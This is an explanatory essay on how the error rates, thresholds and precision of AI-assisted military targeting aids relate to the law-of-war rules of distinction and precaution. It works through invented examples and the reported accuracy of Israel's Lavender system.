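# Error rates and calibration of AI targeting aids under the rules of distinction and precaution

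## What the law asks of an attacker and what a targeting aid does

A targeting aid is software that proposes or ranks possible targets while a person decides on the attack. That person's decision separates it from an autonomous weapon, which selects and strikes targets by itself once someone has switched it on. Armies use such aids in current wars. According to the ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026), decision support built on artificial intelligence is now fully part of armed conflict, mainly in planning, in targeting and in assessing the effects of attacks. (The ICRC is the International Committee of the Red Cross, which has a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to protect people affected by war.)

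Armies and manufacturers usually report an aid's quality as a single accuracy figure. But anyone who orders an attack must satisfy two rules of the law of war. Distinction permits attacks only on lawful targets, and precaution requires the attacker to do everything feasible beforehand to verify that a target is lawful. Neither rule is stated in terms of accuracy, so it is not obvious how an accuracy figure bears on either.

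### The rules

Both rules appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. The United States is not a party, but distinction still binds it as customary law, which grows out of the consistent practice of states. In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, Wolf (2025) says the duty to verify targets is probably customary law too, in both civil wars and wars between states.

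Article 48 obliges the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 51 prohibits attackers from targeting civilians, who keep that protection "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". It also bans indiscriminate attacks, including attacks by any method that the attacker cannot direct at a specific military objective. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

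Under Article 50(1) of the Protocol, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Article 52(3) sets a narrower rule for objects. It covers only those normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house, a school or a place of worship, and in case of doubt the attacker must presume that the enemy is not using them for military action. Neither article specifies how much doubt bars an attack, and lawyers disagree about the threshold.

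Article 57 requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to do everything feasible (the meaning of "feasible" is contested) to verify that the target is a military objective, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it is not. An attacker can therefore break Article 57 by skipping a feasible check, even if no civilian is harmed, and can kill a civilian by mistake without breaking it.

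Proportionality is a separate rule and plays a smaller part here. It forbids an attack on a lawful target if the attacker expects harm to nearby civilians that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. A civilian whom the attacker mistakes for a fighter does not enter that calculation, because the attacker has counted him as the target.

### Who and what an attacker may strike

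"Fighter" here means any person an attacker may lawfully strike, whether a soldier, a member of an armed group with a combat role, or a civilian while taking a direct part in hostilities. Most categories of lawful target, for people and objects, depend on time or conduct.

| Person or object | When an attacker may strike | What brings protection |
|---|---|---|
| Soldier | At any time, also when asleep or off duty | Surrender, capture, or wounds that leave him unable to defend himself, as long as he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. Medics and chaplains have protection from the start |
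| Member of an armed group with a combat role | At any time while the role lasts | The same as for a soldier, or leaving the role |
| Civilian taking a direct part in hostilities | Only during the participation | The end of the participation |
| Tank or artillery piece | Almost always, because of its nature | Very little, short of a change in what it is |
| House, school, bridge or phone mast | While its location, purpose or use meets the test of Article 52 | The end of that use |

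The second and third rows draw heavily on guidance that the ICRC published in 2009. It introduced the term "continuous combat function" for the lasting role of taking a direct part in hostilities on behalf of an organised armed group. According to *Combatant status*, a text by Every Casualty Counts for people who record war deaths, a person with that role resembles a member of a national army and loses protection for as long as he has it. For other civilians, the guidance sets three tests for each act, all of which must be met. The act must be likely to harm the enemy's military operations or to kill or destroy what the law protects, it must cause that harm directly, in one step, and it must serve one side of the conflict against the other. The US Department of Defense takes a wider view of membership in its *Law of War Manual*, so the two approaches can lead to different conclusions about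 the same person on the same evidence. Krebsbach (2017), in *Totality of the Circumstances*, contrasts them.

### How the law judges a mistake

An attacker's decision is judged on the information reasonably available when he made it. Charles Trumbull, a law professor who previously advised the US State Department, sets out this standard in the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). The attacker must make a reasonable, good-faith assessment from what he knows or should know, though that information may be incomplete or even wrong. The law does not require absolute certainty or impose strict liability for harm to civilians.

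The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts more emphasis on the attacker's duties. A human must determine whether an attack is lawful, using all the information reasonably available, of which the aid's output is only one part. Someone who attacks on that output alone is rubber-stamping it. The two positions are compatible, and together they imply that what an army knows, or could easily find out, about how often its aid errs is part of the information available to the person who decides.

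Nowhere does the Protocol state an error rate that a weapon, an aid or a soldier may not exceed. The Lieber Institute article contains an invented example that suggests why a single number would fit badly. An autonomous drone recognises enemy armoured vehicles 99% of the time, but it also takes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. By day that looks unacceptable. If its operators fly it only at night and keep it at least 500 feet from any school, the same drone with the same errors becomes much easier to defend, because the buses are standing empty in places where it does not go. (An empty bus is still a civilian object. Flying at night protects the children, and it takes the exclusion zone to prevent most of the mistaken strikes.)

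An aid's error rate might matter more directly under the ban on indiscriminate attacks. Wolf thinks that using an aid may amount to an indiscriminate attack if an extremely high share of its flags are wrong and no operator catches them. He does not name a figure.

### Kinds of targeting aid

Targeting aids use satellite images, sensor readings, social media feeds and mobile phone signals to produce analyses, recommendations or predictions. How their errors arise depends a good deal on the kind of aid.

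Developers typically train object detectors on images in which people have marked the tanks, launchers or trucks. The software then marks likely matches in new drone or satellite footage, with a label and a score for each. Related software looks for changes in the same place over time. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive piece made with the AI Now Institute, has a fictional example in which an army's algorithms scan satellite images of an enemy town and flag twelve sites of unusual activity in a month. At one, a disused community centre, unmarked trucks come and go. The software has detected trucks and a change of routine, but whether the building is a military objective depends on what the enemy is doing inside it. Since community centres normally serve civilians, Article 52(3) probably applies if the attacker cannot tell.

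Other aids score people, rating everyone in a population by how closely their records, such as phone contacts and changes of address, resemble those of known members of an armed group. Lavender, which the Israeli army reportedly used in Gaza, is the best-known example. An aid like this usually has no record of the person fighting, only records of things that known members also tend to do.

Language models are the newest kind of targeting aid. According to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), armies build them into command and intelligence platforms to summarise and query many sources at once and to generate courses of action. In the US-led campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, US forces reportedly used Palantir's Maven Smart System together with Anthropic's language model Claude to identify priority targets and help select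 munitions. The output of a language model can be a paragraph or a ranked list, sometimes with neither fixed categories nor a score, which makes it unclear what counts as one error.

Armies can also chain these aids together. A truck that a detector has marked may be recorded in someone's file, and an officer may then read a summary based partly on that file. The ICRC warns that an error in one system can compound across the whole process. It also suggests using the same techniques for protection, for instance in tools that track where civilians are or recognise protective emblems.

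### Wolf's stages and the proxy label

Wolf divides the use of a targeting aid into stages, which makes it easier to work out what mistakes an accuracy figure covers. In a hypothetical town of 100,000 adults, 3,000 are fighters in an armed group.

The first stage is legal qualification, in which a commander and his legal advisers decide which class of people they may attack, here the members of the group who have a combat role. Wolf finds few signs that states intend to hand this stage to software. Classification then sorts the adults of the town into targets and non-targets. Someone must first choose a method (soldiers on the spot, analysts with files, or an aid plus an operator) and the features to sort by, and Wolf treats each choice as a stage where things can go wrong. Identification and location come last. The attacker has to find the person the aid flagged, perhaps through his phone,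 and establish that the man at the address is the man on the list.

A patrol that meets a man in enemy uniform has to classify him but does not need to know who he is. Established targeting procedures mostly assume encounters of this sort, where either classification or identification is enough. When an aid classifies people from data without knowing where they are, both are necessary, because the attacker must also establish that the person found is the one on the list. Suppose that nine in ten names on the list belong to fighters and that tracking a listed person's phone leads to the right man nine times in ten. If the two kinds of error are independent, only about eight strikes in ten hit the fighter they were meant for (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81). Someone who tests only the classification will report 90% and miss the identification errors.

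Attackers made mistakes at the last stage before any of this software existed. During the Kosovo war, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the attackers had mistaken it for a different building. Nobody had judged the embassy to be a military objective. Wolf argues that the duty to verify in Article 57 must cover every stage, since otherwise an attacker could qualify a target carefully and then lawfully hit something else through careless identification. This seems right, because the duty is to verify the objectives "to be attacked".

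Classification has a further difficulty that better software does not remove. Wolf distinguishes legally determinative features, which make someone a lawful target, from proxy features, which merely tend to accompany them. If a man is a lawful target because he is transporting munitions for an armed group, an aid that detects the transporting relies on the determinative feature. The simplest proxy is a uniform. A soldier is a lawful target because he belongs to the enemy's armed forces, and his uniform is only evidence that he does. In a war between states where soldiers must wear uniforms and nobody else does, the evidence is so strong that the difference between wearing the uniform and belonging to the armed forces hardly matters.

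Many armed groups deliberately avoid uniforms, so an aid has to combine many weak signs. In a hypothetical example from Wolf, a person who shows all ten signs has a 90% probability of belonging to the class of targets. If one sign is missing, the probability falls to 80% or 75%, depending on which one.

An aid's proxy label is the category it learns to predict from such signs, for example "person in enemy uniform" or "member of the group". It stands in for legal status and can differ from it. A uniform detector that never made a mistake would flag a soldier with his hands up, a soldier unconscious in a ditch and an army medic, although the law protects all three. Testers who scored the detector against its own label would count all three flags as correct and report 100% accuracy.

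Wolf sets these cases aside in a footnote, where he proposes "negative features" that would rule a person out as a target. That could work for a medic wearing a visible red cross. Surrender is harder because, as the ICRC points out, the signals of surrender, injury and direct participation depend heavily on context, and a person's status can change rapidly.

The same thing can happen in the invented town, on a larger scale. Suppose an aid predicts without error who is on the armed group's payroll, which consists of the 3,000 fighters plus 400 cooks, clerks and bookkeepers with no combat role. All 3,400 people it flags fit the label, but 400 of them, about 12%, are civilians under the ICRC's guidance. On the wider American view of membership, some of those 400 might be lawful targets, so the number of wrong flags would depend on which legal view was applied, even with the same software.

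Labels also go out of date. A civilian regains protection when he stops taking direct part in hostilities, and a school regains it when the military unit inside leaves. A record that was correct on Monday can mark a protected person or building as a target on Thursday, and a test on Monday's data would not reveal the error.

Human Rights Watch objects more broadly that targeting aids replace the qualitative, context-dependent judgments the law requires with statistical inference. It wants a moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states have adopted safeguards. The payroll example supports part of the objection, since predicting more accurately who is on the payroll would not show who has a combat role. The flag still has some value, because an entry on the payroll is evidence, and an analyst with enough time could find out what each of the 3,400 people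 does for the group.

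## Detection, false alarms and the choice of a threshold

Even if an aid's proxy label matched legal status perfectly, the aid would still make mistakes, because it has to infer that status from incomplete data. To isolate those mistakes, we assume that the label and the law agree in the invented town, so each of its 100,000 adults either is a fighter or is not. The aid flags some of them, so each adult falls into one of four groups, depending on whether they are a fighter and whether they are flagged.

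| | The aid flags the person | The aid does not flag the person |
|---|---|---|
| Fighter | Correct detection | Miss |
| Civilian | False alarm (a wrong flag) | Correct rejection |

The same table fits objects, with rocket launchers in the top row, say, and farm trucks in the bottom one.

The detection rate is the share of all fighters that the aid flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of all civilians that it flags. In this example there are 3,000 fighters and 97,000 civilians. An aid that flags 2,700 of the fighters has a detection rate of 90% and misses the other 300.

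A detection rate can't be interpreted without the false-positive rate. According to *Definitions and Performance Measures*, the opening chapter of a textbook on automatic target recognition (ATR, the use of algorithms to detect and classify military targets in sensor data), software can always reach 100% detection by declaring a target at every pixel of an image. Similarly, an aid that flagged everyone in a population of 100,000 adults would detect every fighter, but it would also flag every civilian.

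### Overall accuracy

Overall accuracy is the number of correct detections and correct rejections divided by the number of people or objects the aid examined. When targets are rare, correct rejections make up almost all of the cases it gets right. Suppose an aid examines 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are rocket launchers, and a fault stops it from ever raising a flag. It misses all 100 launchers but is still 99% accurate because it gets the other 9,900 vehicles right. In the town, where three adults in a hundred are fighters, an aid that flags nobody is 97% accurate.

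*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which eleven teams built software to spot early cancerous changes in images of the oesophagus. One team measured an accuracy of 97.25% on images it had held back from training, but its model missed roughly a third of the diseased images. The accuracy figure hardly reflects these misses because only about one in twenty images showed disease, so a program that called every image healthy would have scored about 95%.

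Accuracy also depends on whom the aid examines. Suppose the aid in the town also scores 50,000 children and correctly flags none of them. If it previously flagged 4.3% of civilian adults, its false-positive rate falls to 2.8% and its overall accuracy rises from 95.5% to 97%, even though the same number of adults are wrongly on the list.

### From a score to a flag

An AI targeting aid usually computes a score for each person or object and flags those that score above a threshold someone has chosen. The standard way to analyse this is signal detection theory, which dates from the early 1950s and first dealt with picking electronic signals out of noise. Turner (1995), in *Quantifying Human Performance of a Dynamic Military Target Detection Task*, explains the theory for the US Air Force with two overlapping bell curves, one for the scores of non-targets and one for those of targets.

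Suppose the town's civilians have scores that follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the fighters' scores follow one with an average of 3 and the same standard deviation. The distance between the averages, measured in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"), so here d′ = 3. The curves are well separated but still overlap. A taxi driver who often phones members of the group may score 2.5, and a fighter who rarely uses a phone may score 1.5.

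Both rates follow from the position of the threshold. In the notation of *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025), if F₁(t) is the share of targets that score below a threshold t, and F₀(t) the share of non-targets that do, then

detection rate = 1 − F₁(t)

false-positive rate = 1 − F₀(t)

Both rates fall as t rises, so moving the threshold can only improve one of them at the expense of the other.

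If a commander wants the aid to find 90% of the fighters, the threshold has to be 3 − 1.28 = 1.72, because 90% of cases in any bell curve lie above the point 1.28 standard deviations below the average. At that threshold, the aid also flags 4.3% of civilians. Raising the threshold to 2.9, just below the fighters' average, reduces this to 0.19%, but the aid then finds only 54% of the fighters.

Other thresholds give other pairs, and all of them belong to the same software working on the same data.

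| Threshold | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Overall accuracy in the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone flagged | 100% | 100% | 3% |
| 1.50 | 93% | 6.7% | 93.3% |
| 1.72 | 90% | 4.3% | 95.5% |
| 2.33 | 75% | 1.0% | 98.3% |
| 2.90 | 54% | 0.19% | 98.4% |
| 3.72 | 24% | 0.01% | 97.7% |
| Nobody flagged | 0% | 0% | 97% |

At a threshold of 1.72 the aid finds 2,700 fighters but is less accurate than an aid that flags nobody. Raising the threshold from 2.33 to 2.90 cuts the number of civilians flagged to about a fifth, yet changes overall accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point. The highest accuracy any threshold can give in this town is about 98.5%, only a point and a half above that of the aid that flags nobody. It would be hard to choose a sensible threshold from the accuracy column.

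### The ROC curve

Each pair of detection rate and false-positive rate is an operating point. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate on the vertical axis against the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis for every possible threshold. Engineers developed it in the 1950s to evaluate radar receivers. The curve begins at the bottom left, where the threshold is so high that the aid flags nobody, and ends at the top right, where the aid flags everybody. A good classifier's curve climbs steeply and then flattens near the top. If the scores contained no information, the curve would be the straight diagonal between the two corners.

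Turner notes that the slope of the curve at any point equals the height of the targets' bell curve at that threshold divided by the height of the non-targets'. This ratio is how many times as common that exact score is among targets as among non-targets. In the town, it is about 67 at a score of 2.9 and about 2 at a score of 1.72. So with the lower threshold, the list includes people whose score is only about twice as common among fighters as among civilians, with the same flag as someone who scored 5.

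Some software gives only a yes or no, without a score, so it has a single operating point and no curve, although *Definitions and Performance Measures* observes that such software invariably has internal settings someone could adjust. The chapter also doubts that one threshold can be moved over a very wide range, arguing that an ATR system would need changes to its algorithms to work well at an extremely low false-positive rate. If that is right, developers have to know roughly which operating point users want before they build the software, because raising the threshold sharply afterwards will give a worse result than a purpose-built system could.

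### The area under the curve

Researchers often summarize the ROC curve by the area under it, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for a useless one. The area is the average detection rate over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%. It is also the probability that a randomly chosen target scores higher than a randomly chosen non-target. If the two groups' scores follow bell curves with equal spread, the target's score minus the non-target's has an average of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, in units of that spread. The area under the ROC curve is therefore the share of a standard bell curve that lies below d′/√2. With d′ = 3, d′/√2 is 2.12 and the area is about 0.983.

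The area under the ROC curve has two advantages over accuracy. It does not change with the share of fighters in the population, and an aid cannot get a high value by flagging nobody. It is a reasonable way to compare two classifiers before anyone has decided how to use them.

The weakness of the area under the curve is that it weights every part of the horizontal axis equally. The town has 97,000 civilians, so each percentage point of false-positive rate means 970 civilians wrongly flagged. At a rate of about 3.1%, the aid flags as many civilians as there are fighters in the town. At higher rates, which make up almost 97% of the axis and include the operating point with 90% detection, wrong flags outnumber all the fighters the aid could find. An army that took distinction seriously would not strike from such a list without a great deal of further checking, yet nearly all of the 0.983 comes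 from that part of the curve. Only the far left of the curve, where false-positive rates are fractions of a percent, is of much use when nearly everyone examined is a civilian.

Two aids can have the same area under the curve and still differ widely at its left end, where false-positive rates are low. Suppose a second invented aid gives civilians the same scores as the first, but its scores for fighters cluster more tightly around a lower average (an average of 2.37 and a standard deviation of 0.5). Its area is also 0.983, and at 90% detection its false-positive rate is 4.2%, nearly the same as the first aid's. But at a threshold of 2.9, where both aids flag 0.19% of civilians, the first detects 54% of the fighters and the second only 15%, because few of its fighters reach a high score. *FairPOT* (2025), a paper on fairness in machine learning, describes the same pattern more generally. A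 model can have a high area because it ranks the middle of the range well, yet fail to separate the top-scoring people, who are often the ones that matter.

In the cancer contest, the winning team's software had an area of 0.92. The organisers then set a ratio of 100 healthy images to each diseased one, roughly as in routine check-ups, and required the software to find 90% of the disease. Fewer than 4% of its flags were correct, which implies that it wrongly flagged about a quarter of the healthy images. Jaspers and colleagues conclude that measures like the area can hide differences that matter in use, and that developers should treat it as essential to report a specific operating point with its margin of error.

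Statisticians can partly fix this by measuring the area under the curve only up to some low false-positive rate. *Partial AUC Maximization from Positive-unlabeled Data* (2026) recommends this partial area for applications where false positives are especially undesirable. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects the ordinary area when non-targets greatly outnumber targets and users need to limit the share of flags that are wrong. The partial area would distinguish between the two invented aids if the limit were low enough. Somebody would still have to pick that limit, and the partial area would still be an average over a range of operating points, although the army will use only one.

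Kerns (2007), in the US Air Force thesis *Automatic Target Recognition User Interface Tool*, points out that a ROC curve gives the probability of a label when the truth is known, whereas users need the probability that a given label is correct. For flags, this is precision, the share of flags that are correct, and it depends on the share of fighters in the population as well as on the operating point.

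### Searching a landscape

Someone could in principle count the civilians in the town, but the bottom row of the table has no such total for an aid that searches a landscape from the air. The aid may raise a false alarm on a boulder, a hot patch of ground or a gap between two trees, and nobody can count these. Turner argues that in moving video the opportunities for false alarms are nearly infinite, so a false-positive rate would be meaningless.

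One way to calculate a false-positive rate for images is to cut them into tiles the size of a target and count each tile as one opportunity for a false alarm. The rate then depends on the tile size. Suppose an aid raises 30 false alarms per square kilometre, which would overwhelm most analysts. With tiles of 10 by 10 metres, a square kilometre has 10,000 opportunities, so the false-positive rate is 0.3% and the aid is about 99.7% accurate. With tiles of 5 by 5 metres, the false-positive rate is 0.075%, and a manufacturer could truthfully quote either rate.

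Engineers mostly count false alarms per unit of something they can measure, such as a square kilometre, an hour or a video frame. For a camera that looks towards the horizon, where the ground area is impossible to determine, they use the angle of view. They call the result the "false alarm rate". It is easy to confuse with the false-positive rate but, unlike that rate, can be larger than one. When the unit is an area, "false-alarm density" is a clearer name.

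Converting a density into wrong flags per mission takes one multiplication:

expected wrong flags = false alarms per km² × km² searched × number of passes

*Performance of a High-Resolution Polarimetric SAR Automatic Target Recognition System* (Novak, Owirka and Netishen, 1993) describes radar software that worked in three stages. False alarms fell from 30 per square kilometre after the first stage to 3 after the second and 0.3 after the third, while the detection rate for camouflaged vehicles fell from 82% to 75% and then 70%. At these rates, a drone that searched 500 square kilometres once would produce about 15,000 false alarms after the first stage, 1,500 after the second and 150 after the third. If ten camouflaged vehicles were in the area, analysts would receive about seven correct detections along with the final 150 false alarms.

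The estimate of 150 false alarms is also uncertain. Novak and colleagues tested on 5 square kilometres of ground without targets, where a rate of 0.3 per square kilometre amounts to only one or two false alarms. If there were two, the usual 95% limits on the rate run from about 0.05 to 1.4 per square kilometre. A mission covering 500 square kilometres could then produce anywhere from about 25 to about 700 false alarms, and this range doesn't allow for terrain unlike the test ground.

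Rates per second or per hour can mislead because they grow with the width of the strip that the radar scans. Doerry (2011), in *Some comments on GMTI false alarm rate*, writes that a radar for finding moving vehicles is typically specified to have a detection rate of around 85% and around 0.1 false alarms per second, which is 360 an hour, or 1,440 in a four-hour flight. In Doerry's example, radar A scans a strip 1 kilometre wide with 0.1 false alarms per second, and radar B scans 10 kilometres with 0.4. Radar A has the lower rate, but if radar B's operators discarded nine-tenths of its strip, it would have 0.04 false alarms per second, less than half radar A's rate.

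A fair comparison of false alarm rates uses the number of false alarms per unit of area scanned. Doerry calculates this by dividing the false alarms per second by the area the radar scans each second. That area is roughly the radar's turning speed (in radians per second) times the distance to the strip times the strip's width. A radar that turns one degree per second and scans a strip 10 kilometres wide at a distance of 50 kilometres covers about 8.7 square kilometres per second. At 0.1 false alarms per second, it produces about 0.011 false alarms per square kilometre on each pass. One search of 1,000 square kilometres would therefore produce eleven or twelve false alarms on average.

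### What testers count as a false alarm

The number of false alarms depends on how testers count them. According to *Definitions and Performance Measures*, one rock in a video can cause 30 false alarms a second, and testers have to decide whether that is 30 mistakes or one. They also have to decide how to score software that is looking for a military truck and flags the civilian version of the same model. Some testers would score that as a correct detection and others as a false alarm. They can also put such objects in a "don't care" class, in which a flag has no effect on the score.

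The don't-care class is sensible for an engineer testing whether the software can recognise the shape of a truck. But for an attacker, it leaves out the mistake that the rule of distinction is meant to prevent, because a civilian truck is not normally a lawful target. An army that buys an aid because of its low false-alarm density should therefore ask which objects the testers left out. Doerry writes that, to a radar operator, anything that is not a target of interest is a false alarm, including flocks of birds and wind turbines that the radar has detected correctly.

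Very low false-alarm densities are also hard to confirm. According to the same chapter, verifying a rate of 0.001 false alarms per square kilometre is infeasible because testers would have to establish what every relevant object was across an area nearly the size of Connecticut. Connecticut covers about 14,000 square kilometres, so even there the software would be expected to raise only about 14 false alarms. Anyone who advertises such a figure has probably extrapolated it from a much smaller area or assumed a statistical model.

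### Who sets the threshold

The data do not determine the threshold. Turner illustrates this with a pilot's instructions. A pilot who has unlimited munitions, and has heard that his best chance of success is to fire on anything that remotely resembles a target, will use a very low threshold. A pilot who has few munitions and orders to fire only when he is certain will use a high one, even if the two have identical eyesight and sensors. It is striking that the threshold in this example depends so much on the supply of munitions, which has no bearing on whether the object in the crosshairs is civilian.

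An engineer may choose the software's threshold long before any attack. Novak and colleagues set their thresholds so that the software found every one of the uncamouflaged vehicles they had designed it on. In other cases, an intelligence officer who needs a longer list of possible targets may choose the threshold. Wolf notes that stricter standards of accuracy mean missing more real targets, which is a military disadvantage. How to weigh that disadvantage against the harm to civilians is a legal and moral question that measuring the software cannot settle.

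Israel's Lavender reportedly used a threshold of this kind. Fortune (2024), summarising press investigations, reports that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, listed as many as 37,000 people at one point, and was 90% accurate. In the account that Wolf examines, whose factual basis is disputed, it proposed anyone who scored above a defined threshold as a target.

"90% accurate" could mean that the aid found nine in ten members of the armed groups, that nine in ten of its flags were correct, or that it sorted nine in ten residents correctly. On the last reading, the aid would sort fewer residents of the invented town correctly than one that flagged nobody. If the figure is the share of correct flags, it holds only for the threshold at which it was measured. Lowering the threshold adds people with lower scores, so a figure from a list of 10,000 names would probably be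 too high for a list of 37,000.

An accuracy figure is therefore incomplete without its operating point, meaning the detection rate and the false-positive rate (or the false-alarm density) at the threshold the army uses. Reporting these takes little extra work, since testers must count the four outcomes to calculate accuracy. They should also report the data on which they counted them. *Definitions and Performance Measures* warns that a ROC curve applies to one particular test set, and that a threshold set on a system in the field may not perform as expected on new data. If the civilians in the next town score only half a standard deviation higher than those in the test, perhaps because more of them have relatives in the armed group, the threshold of 2.9 will flag 0.8% of them instead of 0.19%.

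## How the share of fighters decides what a flag means

Suppose an officer in the invented town receives the aid's list and wants to know how likely a person on it is to be a fighter. This probability is the list's precision, and it can be far lower than the detection rate when most of the people examined are civilians.

At a threshold of 1.72, the aid flags 2,700 of the town's fighters and about 4,160 of its civilians, so its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 39%. At a threshold of 2.9, it flags about 1,620 fighters and 180 civilians. Precision rises to 90%, but the aid misses about 1,380 fighters.

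### Bayes' theorem

Dividing all these counts by the size of the population gives a formula that works for a population of any size. It is a form of Bayes' theorem, the rule for reversing a conditional probability (here, from the chance that a fighter gets a flag to the chance that someone with a flag is a fighter):

precision = (detection rate × base rate) ÷ (detection rate × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

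The numerator is the share of the population who are fighters and get a flag, and the denominator is the share who get a flag at all. For the town at the lower threshold, the fraction is (0.9 × 0.03) ÷ (0.9 × 0.03 + 0.043 × 0.97), or 39% again.

The same rule is easier to use in one's head if it is written in odds:

odds that a flag is correct = odds before the flag × (detection rate ÷ false-positive rate)

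Before any flag, the odds that an adult in the town is a fighter are 3 to 97. A flag at the lower threshold multiplies those odds by 21, to 63 to 97. A flag at the higher threshold multiplies them by about 290, to 870 to 97. The multiplier depends on the aid and its threshold, but the starting odds depend on where the aid is used. If the aid flags the same shares of fighters and civilians in another place, its precision will still change if the share of fighters there is different.

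| Fighters among the people examined | Precision at threshold 1.72 | Precision at threshold 2.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | 99% |
| 10% | 70% | 97% |
| 3% (the town) | 39% | 90% |
| 1% | 17% | 75% |
| 0.3% | 6% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 22% |

Precision is 90% both for the strict threshold in the town and for the loose threshold in a place where three people in ten are fighters. If an army measured 90% precision around an enemy barracks and then used the same software and threshold in the town, most of the people on the resulting list would be civilians.

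By the same formula, an aid needs a multiplier of about 290 to reach 90% precision in the town. If the army also wants it to find 90% of the fighters, its false-positive rate can be no higher than about 0.3%, a fourteenth of the invented aid's rate at that level of detection.

### Buses and armoured vehicles

The hypothetical drone that Trumbull describes for the Lieber Institute recognises 99% of armoured vehicles and mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. The share of its strikes that hit buses also depends on how many vehicles of each kind are in the area. Suppose an army sends enough drones to examine every vehicle in an area once and strike everything they flag. If there are 20 armoured vehicles and 50 buses, the drones strike about 20 armoured vehicles and 5 buses, so a fifth of the strikes hit buses. If there are 5 armoured vehicles and 200 buses, they strike about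 5 armoured vehicles and 20 buses, so four fifths of the strikes hit buses.

Trumbull's remedies, flying at night and staying at least 500 feet from schools, change which vehicles the drone encounters without changing its software. Suppose that 190 of the 200 buses stand in school car parks at night. The drones then examine only ten buses and strike one, along with the five armoured vehicles, so mistakes fall from four fifths of the strikes to a sixth. The base rate of armoured vehicles among those examined has risen from about 2% to 33%.

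This works only if the operators know where the buses are. Trumbull expects them to confirm the locations of schools beforehand. If half of the drivers take their buses home instead of leaving them at the schools, the drones encounter 100 buses and strike ten, and two thirds of the strikes are still mistakes.

The example is also simpler than a real street because its only civilian vehicles are buses. Suppose the area also contains 10,000 cars, and the drone mistakes one car in a thousand for an armoured vehicle. That adds ten wrong strikes, twice as many as 50 buses would cause, and keeping the drone away from schools would prevent few of them. A false-positive rate for "civilian vehicles" is an average over buses, cars and tractors, so it changes with the mix of traffic even if the drone's error rate for each type stays the same.

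### The 90% reported for Lavender

Most of the public evidence on Lavender's accuracy comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), for which the journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) draws on the same interviews. According to the officers, about two weeks into the war that began in October 2023, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They found it 90% accurate in identifying affiliation with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the evidence behind each name, and officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds reviewing each one. At its peak the list had 37,000 names.

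The IDF (Israel Defense Forces) rejects this account. In its reply to the Guardian, it denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described the system in question as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack, and said analysts must verify every target independently. The reply contains no error rate.

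Some evidence from the army is hard to reconcile with that description. A Human Rights Watch question-and-answer document on Israeli digital tools in Gaza cites a February 2023 presentation by the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division. He described software that rates people by their likely association with a militant group. According to +972 Magazine, he also said that his unit ranks the results and sets the threshold, and that people make the final decisions. Human Rights Watch believes the software was either Lavender or something built on the same technology.

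Elliott, in *Expedient or Reckless?*, thinks the two accounts largely fit together. On his reading, the army describes what the software was designed for and how targeting is supposed to work, and the officers describe what their colleagues did with it in the first weeks of the war. A former military lawyer replied to him, objecting to building so much on unnamed sources. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, adds that outsiders can't fully check the reports unless the army opens its systems. Abraham has since co-directed a documentary, *NAZA*. Zlochin (2026), in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, doubts that the film's witnesses had first-hand knowledge of the decisions they describe. The calculations below therefore show what the reported figures would imply if they are correct.

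The staff reportedly sampled people whom Lavender had already selected, so the share of correct names in that sample is an estimate of precision. The check could not have measured the detection rate, because the sample did not include the fighters whom Lavender missed.

If the whole list had a precision of 90%, about 3,700 of the 37,000 names were wrong. Lavender reportedly scored most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, so false positives made up about 0.16% of residents. That share looks small partly because so many residents are children. The Guardian describes the people on the list as men, and roughly a quarter of Gaza's residents are adult men, so the rate among civilian men would be around 0.7%.

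Testing whether "90% accurate" could have meant something else requires an assumption about the number of fighters. The Guardian reports a pre-war American and Israeli estimate of 25,000 to 30,000 members for Hamas's military wing. Lavender also covered Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, so 35,000 is a reasonable figure for both groups.

If 35,000 of the 2.3 million residents were fighters, and Lavender flagged 90% of fighters and left 90% of civilians alone (a specificity of 90%, or a false-positive rate of 10%), it would have flagged 31,500 fighters and about 226,500 civilians. Only 12% of those 258,000 flags would have been correct. Assuming 25,000 or 45,000 fighters instead would change the total by only 8,000. Lavender's list had 37,000 people, so it cannot have had these rates. The 90% figure also cannot be the share of all residents whom Lavender sorted correctly. Even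 if all 37,000 flags had been wrong and Lavender had missed every fighter, it would have made 72,000 mistakes among 2.3 million people, an overall accuracy of about 97%.

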